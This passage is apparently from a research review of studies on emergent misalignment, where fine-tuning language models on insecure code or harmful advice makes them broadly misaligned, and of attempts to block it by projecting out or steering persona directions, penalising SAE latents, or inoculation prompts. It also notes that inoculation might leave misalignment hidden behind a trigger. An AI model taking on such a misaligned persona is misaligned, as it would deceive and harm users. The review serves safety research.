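Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of a complete block. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice and chose 20 SAE latents that could both induce and repair misalignment. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty whenever one of these latents moved in the misaligned direction, relative to its value in the original model on the same text. Applied to the same latents across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced broad misalignment by an average of 93% and the models' success at the narrow harmful task by only about 4%. The training loss rose only modestly, further evidence that the models were still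 learning the data. Penalising random latents, or those that had changed the most, worked much less well or not at all.

This is better evidence than Nadaf's that a block can stop the spread without stopping the learning. Both measures again depend on grader models, but that matters less here because one falls while the other hardly changes.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, which is evidence that the penalised latents were not strictly necessary for it. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was still passing through that layer, apparently along directions the penalty did not cover. A new search found other latents there that could steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising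 these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower.

The 20 latents were therefore the easiest route to broad misalignment, but longer training produced it by another route. Nadaf's block still worked after a second training pass, but that model had still not shown the narrow behaviour, so it is unclear whether a complete block prevents such rerouting or just prevents the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

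### How much a random subspace removes

Nadaf's random control had the same number of directions as the persona subspace, at the same layers, but it removed less activity. On average, a random four-dimensional subspace contains 4/5,120 of an activation's squared length, or 0.08%, and the persona subspace contains more. Before training, Nadaf set a minimum level of activity for the removal experiment to go ahead. At least one persona direction reached 5% of an activation's typical length, while a random direction would usually reach about 1%.

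In other models too, a learned direction can account for much more of the variation in activations than a random one. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variation, while random directions averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Training may have gone normally with the random subspace blocked because the model hardly used that subspace. Blocking a heavily used subspace unrelated to personas might also have disrupted the learning.

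A *usage-matched control* would remove as much activity as removing the persona subspace does. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes one way to build such a control for SAE latents: add randomly chosen latents until their combined contribution to the activations is as large as that of the latents under study. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws random directions from the eight along which activations vary most. It also uses a stricter control that keeps the original pairs of texts but reverses about half of the differences, chosen at random, before averaging them.

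That stricter control would fail for Nadaf's subspace. The main directions of a set of differences are computed from the products δδᵀ, where δ is one difference, and reversing δ leaves the product unchanged, so the "random" subspace would be identical to the real one. The study's existing subspaces for style and topic are a more promising control. They come from the same procedure and have the same number of directions, and the model presumably uses them. If blocking the style subspace during training removed a similar amount of activity but left misalignment near 27%, general disruption would be a much less likely explanation.

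Nadaf tested one alternative explanation, that the block worked by keeping fine-tuning from weakening the model's usual assistant character. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for that character, with an average cosine of 0.565. OpenAI found that misaligned models have weakened assistant features, and that strengthening those features repairs the models. Nadaf removed the assistant direction from the persona subspace and repeated the training with only the remainder blocked. Misalignment was still 0.0%, so the result does not depend on that direction. The narrow behaviour also still disappeared (0.0016), so the main problem remains.

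### The experiment that would separate the explanations

At least four accounts fit the blocked model's two zeros:

- The block stopped the model from learning from the bad data.
- Giving reckless financial advice is itself an expression of the persona, so there was no separate narrow behaviour to keep. Nadaf considers this plausible.
- The block cost the model its ability to portray a bad character of any kind.
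- The model learned to give bad advice with the subspace missing, and the subspace's usual "careful" activity overrode this once the block came off.

The fourth would be easy to check by testing the blocked model with the block still on. If it then gave reckless financial advice, it had learned the task. The training loss under the block would also show whether the model had fitted the bad data.

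For the third, Nadaf already had a suitable test but did not run it on this model. It has 120 prompts that call for text such as a villain's dialogue, and it compares the probability of an in-character answer with that of a refusal or an answer that goes astray. An aligned model can also do well on it, so the test measures something separate from the outcome. If the blocked model could still write a convincing villain, that would show the block had not destroyed its ability to represent one.

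A related experiment gives some reason to expect that the persona block will lower the in-character score. Nadaf prevented a fine-tune from changing the weights along eight directions shared by three misaligned models. The in-character score fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 under a random constraint. Broad misalignment fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf constrained weights rather than activations, so the persona block may not have the same effect.

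*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, by Costa and Vicente, offers another way to measure the ability. They have models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing different characters, then measure how much the answers vary between characters and how consistent they are within each one. If a blocked model had lost its general understanding of character, its answers should vary less between characters.

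The in-character test would not distinguish between the first two accounts. That would require a narrow task that a grader can score without judging alignment, such as writing insecure code, with the persona subspace chosen in advance and a usage-matched subspace blocked for comparison. If the model learned to write insecure code under both blocks but became broadly misaligned only when the comparison subspace was blocked, the persona would be necessary for the broader misalignment rather than for learning the task. Drake and Eberstadt's experiment comes closest to this test, but they derived their direction from answers that were already misaligned, and their control matched only the direction's size.

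Nadaf's results all come from LoRA training on one 14-billion-parameter model. They may not carry over to other methods, since Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from its persona during full fine-tuning made the misalignment worse.

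## When the feature matters under one training method and not another

Drake and Eberstadt found that reversal in a larger study of the Qwen2.5 family, where the role of the persona direction changed with the training method, the data and the model size.

In the main comparison, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA in some runs and full fine-tuning in others. All runs used the same starting weights, data and plain-text prompt format. They then sampled 800 answers from each model to eight questions unrelated to code, and reported misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

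After training on insecure code, 3.4% of the chat model's answers were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. To check whether the insecure code was responsible, the researchers trained matching models on secure code. With LoRA, insecure code produced 3.31 percentage points more misalignment than secure code (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28). With full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.16 points, and the interval included zero. Other learning rates and up to three passes through the data did not bring out misalignment under full fine-tuning either.

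### Higher ranks and smaller models

The *rank* of a LoRA is the number of independent directions that its addition to a weight matrix can use. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32B chat model at four ranks:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
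| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The second column matters because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which leaves fewer prose answers that could be misaligned. Misalignment fell with rank by both measures, so a shift from prose to code does not explain the trend.

The researchers also measured each model's *drift*, the change in its average activation on a fixed set of prompts. They compared it with a persona direction, computed as the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine between the two was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. After full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the model had moved away from the persona. The cosine stayed negative when the researchers kept only the strongest components of the full weight change, regardless of how many they kept. Full fine-tuning therefore probably did not strengthen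 the persona and then mask it with other changes.

In the 14B and 7B models, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1, so a study of only those models would have had almost no misalignment to explain.

Each rank had only one training run, and an earlier experiment produced a different curve. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each, on the coding version of the same 32B model. Misalignment started low, rose to a peak at a rank of about 50, then fell. This curve is uncertain too, because the misalignment rate was only about 2% and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions. Misalignment declined at high ranks in both studies, but the results differed at low ranks.

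### The larger drift did not track behaviour

Fine-tuning might cause misalignment simply by undoing the training that turned the base model into a well-behaved assistant. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt measured drift along a second direction, the difference between the original base and chat models. The table shows the results for the chat model, with distances in the units of the activations.

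| Training | Drift back towards the base model | Cosine of drift with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | 58.8 | +0.11 |
| LoRA, secure code | 62.2 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | 123.1 | −0.10 |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | 117.2 | −0.05 |

All four models moved back towards the base model, by about the same proportion of their total drift (cosines of 0.75 to 0.80). Only the model trained with LoRA on insecure code moved towards the persona, by 8.8 units, less than a sixth of its movement towards the base model. The change that tracked behaviour was therefore not the largest one, which fits what Wang and colleagues found when they ranked SAE latents by how much they had changed.

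This is good evidence against the simplest version of the "undoing" explanation, because the fully fine-tuned models moved about twice as far towards the base model but stayed almost free of misalignment. The evidence for the persona is weaker. Drake and Eberstadt computed the persona direction from the answers of a LoRA model trained on insecure code, so it is unsurprising that such models moved along it. The comparison also can't show that full fine-tuning produces misalignment by some other route, since it produced almost none on this data.

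### Transplanting the direction

To test whether the direction causes misalignment, the researchers computed it in one fine-tuned model and added it to another model that had not had the same fine-tuning. They call this a *transplant*. In the terms used here it is steering rather than patching, because the experimenter chooses the dose. They made two versions, with 2,000 answers per condition:

| Source of the direction | Model that received it | Persona direction | Random direction | Nothing added |
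|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model trained on insecure code | Original base model | 71 misaligned | 18 | 11 |
| Base model trained on insecure code | Model trained on secure code | 67 misaligned | 1 | 3 |

A sentiment direction added at the same strength also had almost no effect. Across three further training seeds, the transplant produced an average of 2.83% misalignment, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but appeared on all eight questions, so the direction can evidently cause some broad misalignment in a model that never trained on the bad data. Like other steering results, this doesn't show how much of the misalignment after fine-tuning came through the direction.

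Drake and Eberstadt's own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the base model contains the persona but can't express it coherently until instruction training. The base model gave 71 misaligned answers in the first transplant. In a later experiment, adding the direction made the base model misaligned, but two instruction-tuned models resisted.

Drake and Eberstadt excluded a fourth seed from the transplant average because its LoRA run produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to compute a direction. They disclose this, and the exclusion seems reasonable for the transplant. But this was an ordinary LoRA run on insecure code, and without any intervention its rate of misaligned answers was nearly as low as with full fine-tuning.

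This variation makes an earlier result less convincing. In that result, removing the persona direction during training cut misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, but there was only one run per condition, so chance differences between seeds could produce a drop that large.

The claim that the model kept its coding skill also needs a qualification. Its rate of insecure code (8.0%) was close to the random control's (10.4%), but the ordinary LoRA model's rate was 27.8% by what appears to be the same measure. If it is the same measure, both blocked models learned much less insecure coding than the ordinary model did, and the persona block reduced this learning only slightly more than the random block did.

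### Openly bad advice

Full fine-tuning did cause misalignment when the researchers replaced the insecure code with 7,049 harmful answers to medical questions, which Turner and colleagues had released with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). These answers are openly harmful, whereas insecure code contains no statement of harmful intent. After this training, 22% of the 32B chat model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice.

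As mentioned earlier, removing a persona direction from this finished model roughly halved misalignment. That edit covered a band of late layers, and removing a random direction there left the misalignment rate at about 22%. Removing the persona direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1%, though more answers became incoherent. The persona therefore seems to matter to this model's behaviour, even though the model was fully fine-tuned.

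Removing the direction computed from insecure-code models did not have the same effect as removing the one computed from the medical model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, after adjusting for how much more activations vary along some directions than others. Directions from insecure-code runs that differed only in their seed had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so the difference between code and medicine is much larger than the variation between runs. A defence built on a persona direction from one kind of bad data may therefore miss the misalignment that another kind produces.

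### Steering away made misalignment worse

The most surprising result comes from fully fine-tuning the 7B model on the bad medical advice. Throughout training, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed multiple of the persona direction from the activations, which ought to discourage the model from adopting the persona. Misalignment doubled instead:

| Training on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers |
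|---|---|
| No steering | 24.2% on average |
| Steering away from the persona | 49.7% on average |
| Steering along a random direction | 15.5% to 19.4% |

The first version of the study used one seed per condition, and the latest uses three. The increase was between 23 and 27 points in each seed. In the first seed, half the dose raised misalignment from 24.0% to 37.8%, so the effect grew with the dose. The reversal is therefore better supported than the training-time ablation, which had a smaller effect and only one seed.

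Their explanation is that the training compensated for the steering. Steering and projection both seem to take the persona away, but they affect training differently. Projection holds the value along the persona direction at zero and lets no learning signal pass back along it, so the loss gives the earlier layers no reason to raise or lower that value. Steering away replaces each activation h with

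h − c d

where d is the persona direction, scaled to length one, and c is a fixed dose. The value along d is then only c lower than it would have been. The gradient passes through unchanged, and the earlier layers can cancel the steering by raising the value.

In an invented example, the original model has a value of 1 along the persona direction, and a value of 3 would fit the bad medical advice best. Ordinary training raises the value by 2. If the experimenter subtracts 4 throughout training, the later layers receive −3 at the start, and training has to raise the value by 6 before they receive 3. When the steering stops, the 4 is no longer subtracted and the value is 7. If the experimenter adds 4 instead, the later layers receive 5 at the start, training lowers the value by 2, and the model ends up at −1 once the steering stops.

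Researchers already use this opposite version, called *preventative steering*, as a defence. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it on three chat models while fine-tuning them to be sycophantic or to hallucinate. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trained trait in 89% to 100% of cases. With the strongest steering, sycophancy fell to between 28% and 76%, depending on the model, and hallucination to between 70% and 95%.

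These reductions are in the direction that compensation would produce, but they are partial and come from single runs. The steering also changed behaviour it was not meant to affect. Steering with the hallucination direction reduced one model's compliance with harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still hallucinated in 77% of cases. Adding a direction during training can evidently change much more than the trait it is named after, so the results are hard to attribute to that trait.

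### What the reversal shows about the medical fine-tune

Drake and Eberstadt take the reversal as evidence that ordinary training on bad medical advice works through the persona, but compensation alone does not establish this. Suppose ordinary training left the persona direction at its original value of 1 and caused misalignment by another route. Subtracting 4 could still raise the loss by disturbing the model, and training would then restore the value that the later layers normally receive. When the steering stopped, the persona value would be 4 units too high. The result would resemble adding the direction to a finished model, which is already known to cause misalignment.

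The random controls do not rule out this possibility. A random direction of the same length probably has little effect on the model's answers, so training would compensate for it only slightly, and any compensation that remained after the steering stopped would do little harm. Training on *good* medical advice while steering away from the persona would be a better control. If that model also became misaligned when the steering stopped, the steering would be causing misalignment without the bad data.

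Researchers could check for the compensation by measuring how far each steered model moved along the persona direction and by testing the models with the steering left on. If the explanation is right, misalignment with the steering on should fall back to roughly the rate after ordinary training.

In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered the 7B model towards the persona while fully fine-tuning it on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than when they steered along a random direction. They conclude that pushing a model along the persona direction during training isn't enough to make it misaligned. But if training compensates for steering, we would expect this result anyway, because training doesn't have to strengthen a direction that is already being added.

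They also propose a rule for when removing the persona direction during training helps. In their view it works for data such as insecure code, where the persona is a shortcut to the trained behaviour, and can backfire for openly harmful data, where the persona is one part of a solution spread across the weights. The available experiments do not isolate the kind of data:

| Study | Data | Change during training | Method and model size | Misalignment |
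|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code | Projection | LoRA, 32B | 4.75% → 1.6% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Bad medical advice | Steering away | Full fine-tuning, 7B | 24% → 50% |
| Nadaf | Reckless financial advice | Projection | LoRA, 14B | 27.7% → 0.0% |

The first two rows differ in the data, the intervention, the training method and the size of the model. The third row counts against the rule, because Nadaf used openly harmful data and projection still prevented both misalignment and the narrow behaviour. Nadaf points out that projection and signed steering are different operations, and this seems the most likely reason for the opposite results. Someone would have to run both interventions on the 7B medical fine-tune to confirm it.

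### Changing what the data imply

Another way to prevent misalignment is to change the training prompts instead of the activations. Drake and Eberstadt use *inoculation*, a method from Tan and colleagues (2025) in which the training prompt gives the model an innocent reason to produce the bad answer. Before each coding request, they added a sentence describing the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for.

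With this framing, misalignment after LoRA fell from 4.75% to 0.0% in the 32B chat model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. Movement along the persona direction also fell to nearly zero. The share of the chat model's answers that were coherent code rose from 65% to 87%, so the training had not simply broken the model.

The framing changed both the behaviour and the feature, so this result does not show that one caused the other. The framing might prevent misalignment by making the persona unnecessary, or do so in another way that keeps the persona direction low as a consequence.

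Nadaf found that the effect begins with the first weight update. A similar framing reduced how far that update shifted the model towards misaligned answers, and a scrambled version had only about a tenth of this effect. However, Nadaf did not continue the training to see how the model turned out.

Inoculation may also make the bad behaviour conditional instead of preventing it. In tests without the framing, the chat model's rate of insecure code fell from 27.8% to 9.7%. The model may have learned less of the insecure habit, or it may have learned to write insecure code mainly when the prompt describes a security exercise. Nadaf cites evidence that this kind of conditioning can hide broad misalignment until a prompt contains the right trigger. Testing the inoculated model with the training sentence restored would show whether that happened here.

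### The shortcut explanation

Drake and Eberstadt propose one explanation for most of these results. A low-rank LoRA can't easily learn a new mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a character who would write such code, and that character then affects the model's behavior everywhere. Full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn the narrow skill separately. Bad medical advice is already close to broad misalignment, so learning to give it has broad effects under either method.

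Cundy had suggested much the same idea a year earlier, comparing it to method acting. The idea is plausible and fits the main contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it can also fit quite different results. Cundy expected misalignment to peak at middle ranks, because very low ranks can't learn anything new, and found such a peak. Drake and Eberstadt found the highest rate at rank 1, which they attribute to low-rank training relying most on the shortcut. Their rank 1 model also wrote very little insecure code (1.4%), which is odd if the persona is a shortcut to writing such code.

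The main direct evidence is how fast the training loss changed when the researchers added a small amount of the persona direction to the original chat model. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so strengthening the persona would help the model fit the insecure code. In the 7B model the slope was close to zero, which could explain why this smaller model did not become misaligned.

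But the slope on *secure* code was −0.37, about 70% as large, and LoRA on secure code did not move the model towards the persona. So training doesn't necessarily use a direction that would reduce the loss. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope had shrunk to −0.004, which Drake and Eberstadt take to mean that the persona had become unnecessary. Training tends to flatten the loss along any direction it can adjust, so a small slope at the end is only weak evidence of a separate mechanism. Measuring the slope on the finished LoRA model would provide a useful comparison.

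There is also little evidence that the model learned the habit of writing insecure code under full fine-tuning. Across eight checkpoints, its rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% to 10.8%, but the model trained on secure code finished at 9.7%. The insecure model's code had a worse average security score at every checkpoint after the first, but the final scores were only five points apart (32 against 37). If the model learned so little, that could partly explain why its misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint.

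Another experiment limited the size of the full weight change instead of its rank. Misalignment stayed at or below 1.12%, which Drake and Eberstadt take to mean that the structure of the update matters rather than its size. However, even the weakest limit cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, and stronger ones cut it to zero. Misalignment may therefore have stayed low because the model was no longer learning the task, so training did not favor misalignment as a shortcut to it.

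The researchers then compared the loss slope in four fully fine-tuned 32B models with how misaligned each had become:

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm, 0–100 | Size of the slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

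Ranking the four datasets by slope puts them in the right order of misalignment, but ranking them by how explicit the harm is does not. A measure unrelated to misalignment would order four datasets correctly one time in 24, and each slope comes from one run. Because the slope comes from the finished model, it also isn't a prediction in the usual sense, and by then it would be simpler to ask the model some questions and count the misaligned answers.

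Based on the explanation, Drake and Eberstadt also expect LoRA on bad medical advice, an untested combination, to cause broad misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that each of its datasets misaligned all nine models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. This supports the expectation, but almost any explanation of broad misalignment would lead to the same one.

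GPT-4o is a harder case. Wang and colleagues made it broadly misaligned by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5. They can't measure that distance in GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that even in Qwen2.5 their geometric measure of it barely separates medical advice from code. Until someone can measure the distance before training, the shortcut explanation is compatible with either outcome for a new model and can't be used to predict which will occur.

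## Whether the named feature is the right one

Calling a direction a "persona" or "refusal" direction is a claim about what it represents. Ablation, steering and patching only test the direction's effects, which they can measure precisely even if the name is wrong.

Suppose researchers look for the direction behind refusals by comparing requests about poisons and explosives with questions about baking and homework. The first group is harmful, but its topics are also unusual. Suppose too that the model has one direction for harm and another, at right angles to it, for unusual topics, and that every harmful prompt has a value of 1 along both directions while every harmless prompt has a value of 0. The difference-in-means direction is then (1, 1), an equal blend of the two concepts.

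Now take two models, one that refuses when the harm value is above 0.5 and another that refuses when the unusual-topic value is above 0.5. Removing the blended direction moves (1, 1) to (0, 0), which ends refusals in both models. Adding it moves (0, 0) to (1, 1), which makes both refuse. A random direction would do almost nothing in either. Thousands more prompts of the same two kinds would not help, but prompts that separate the concepts would:

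| Question | Harm | Unusual topic | Model that refuses harm | Model that refuses unusual topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a poison | 1 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses |
| How to bake bread | 0 | 0 | Answers | Answers |
| How to read a partner's messages secretly | 1 | 0 | Refuses | Answers |
| How medieval scribes made ink | 0 | 1 | Answers | Refuses |

With all four kinds of prompt, researchers could also compute a separate direction for each concept and ablate them one at a time.

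In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the evidence is compatible with only one value of it. The first two kinds of prompt alone are enough to identify the direction's effect on refusals, but not its meaning. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a direction labelled "honesty" that might equally represent formality, if the honest texts in the comparison were also the formal ones. They recommend repeating the test with several contrasting sets of texts, because a label describes a feature only relative to the texts used to find it.

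### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests in a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible subnetwork, or *circuit*, on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

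They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is on and that the two are not both on. The other checks for A without B and for B without A. They looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps and tested each match by patching, which meant replacing a step's value with its value from another input. A match passed if the network's output always changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 matches passed, including some for each algorithm.

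As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms.

Some of this variety is probably real redundancy. A network with spare neurons may compute XOR in several places, in which case several circuits are correct. But redundancy can't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations. A more serious doubt is that the result may not apply to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, which leaves few ways to tell explanations apart. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model learns far more tasks than that, but it also has far more neurons, which should increase the number. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears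 in large models needs to show why.

### Convincing findings from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

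In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For example, other researchers have found SAE latents with apparently clear meanings in random language models. Méloux and colleagues also show that a simple classifier can partly tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a random copy of BERT, an early language model. The classifier can learn to do this because words like "wonderful" and "terrible" produce different activations even when the weights are random.

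Their remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and see how often a copy does as well as the trained one. With B copies, the p-value is

(1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

One test compared BERT with 20 random copies of it. At every layer, classifiers trained on the real model's activations predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than classifiers trained on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, they were significantly better than the random copies' classifiers only at the middle layers.

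Twenty copies are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if the trained model beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A simple correction for testing all 12 of BERT's layers would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which would take at least 239 copies to reach. Without that correction, the test could produce a false positive in the same way as the salmon study.

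The paper itself calls passing this test a very low bar. Passing can show that a finding depends on something the model learned, but a trained model may have learned about both harm and unusual topics, and a direction that blends the two would pass. Studies of fine-tuning also need a closer comparison than random weights, because the model already had most of its features before fine-tuning. The original model and a matched benign fine-tune are better baselines.

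The paper also points out that the effect of a fully specified intervention on a given model is identifiable, because anyone can run the intervention and measure the result. But that result doesn't identify the edited component as the place where the mechanism lies, because other components may be able to produce the same behaviour. A mediated share can therefore be a sound measurement even when nobody knows what the feature means.

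### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

The Fourier circles in the months experiment had a clear meaning but carried almost none of the gain from training. The opposite can also happen, where patching a direction has exactly the expected effect although the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

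hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3)

Unit 3 holds the input and passes it to the output. Unit 1 also holds the input, but it is *disconnected* because its output weight is zero. Unit 2 is *dormant*, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it were active.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in activations from an input of 5, which are (5, 0, 5). Patching unit 3 changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, even though unit 3 still has its original value. This happens because unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to unit 2, which is normally dormant but can affect the output.

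Real models offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 neurons whose activity feeds into only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions in the neurons' activity have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues therefore suggest removing the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero and patching again. If the effect mostly disappears, the original patch probably relied on a dormant pathway.

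They tried this on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the name that has not been repeated. They searched for the directions that, when patched, did the most to switch the model to the wrong name. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
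|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the full activation after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the neurons looks like an illusion. Patching it had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't change the output of later weights. The direction in the full activation passed the check.

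Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that useful representations will often lie partly along directions that later weights ignore, so this alone is no reason for suspicion. To show this, they apply the check to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. They calculate that patching only the part that the output uses changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the check would reject unit 3.

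That result depends on the length of the direction. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened version. If we scale it back to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. But the illusory direction then passes too. This network's output uses only one direction, so the two candidates are identical once we remove the parts that don't affect the output. We therefore can't use this small network to tell whether the check works. The check is more informative in GPT-2, whose layers use hundreds of directions.

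Wu and colleagues also argue that a patch that switches only 4.2% of answers has found nothing, so there is no illusion to explain. They note that lowering the probability of the right answer from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the preference without changing any answers. That warning about the measure is fair, but GPT-2 began with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that preference lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a considerable effect even though most answers stay the same.

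The danger is greatest when researchers find a direction by searching for the largest effect, because the search can combine disconnected and dormant parts. A difference-in-means direction is less vulnerable because a dormant unit has about the same average on both sets of texts, so it contributes almost nothing to the difference. Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could override facts in layers where causal tracing found little sign of them. Makelov and colleagues show that editing a layer's weights can activate such a pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact.

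### Darker character or weaker characters

Researchers also disagree about what persona features mean in broad misalignment. The usual explanation assumes that the model shifts towards a darker character but can still play others as well as before. In May 2026, Costa and Vicente proposed that the training also damages that ability, so that the model can no longer keep characters distinct and consistent. They call this *persona-model collapse*. If they are right, a repair that subtracts a direction might reverse the shift but could not restore the lost distinctions.

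Four large models, including GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on insecure code and on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

The answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. The models were also less consistent when they answered the same question as the same character. Consistency fell by 75% on average, so the spread of repeated answers roughly quadrupled. But it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general.

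Answers also varied more between characters after training on insecure code, by 70% on average. If characters were merging, we would expect their answers to become more alike. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to the extreme ratings, which push characters' averages apart. That is reasonable, but it means collapse could move this measure in either direction, so the measure can't distinguish between the two accounts.

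Three other measurements are better at separating them:

| Measurement | Expected from a shift | Expected from collapse | Result for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency within each character | Little change | Falls | Fell by 75% (60% for secure code) |
| Ratings without role play | Match those of a dark character | Match no particular character | Did not match the dark characters tested |
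| Number of directions along which characters differ | No change if all characters shift equally | Falls | Fell slightly, mainly in the last layers |

Costa and Vicente asked the original models to give ratings while playing toxic characters, and these characters rated care and fairness low. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated nearly everything highly when they answered as themselves. This counts against a simple shift to one of those characters, but it doesn't rule out a shift to a deceptive character, who might well claim to value fairness.

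The last measurement in the table uses activations. Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and recorded its activation at the end of each one. They then computed the *participation ratio*,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If characters differ equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if they differ along only one, it is 1. Adding the same "dark" vector to every character would leave it unchanged, and so would moving every character halfway towards the same villain.

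At the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two drops differed by only half a percentage point. The result comes from one training run per condition, and it doesn't exclude every kind of shift. If training moved some characters much further towards the villain than others, more of the variation would lie along that one direction and the ratio would fall, even if the model could still distinguish the characters.

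General damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. None of the four models became detectably less accurate on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no errors on a simple lookup task that required the same kind of one-number answer. But the evidence shows only that some loss of consistency accompanies misalignment, not that it causes it. The two accounts are also compatible, as Costa and Vicente acknowledge. Wang and colleagues' steering results show that strengthening a dark persona can be enough to misalign a model, but not whether fine-tuning damages the other characters as well.

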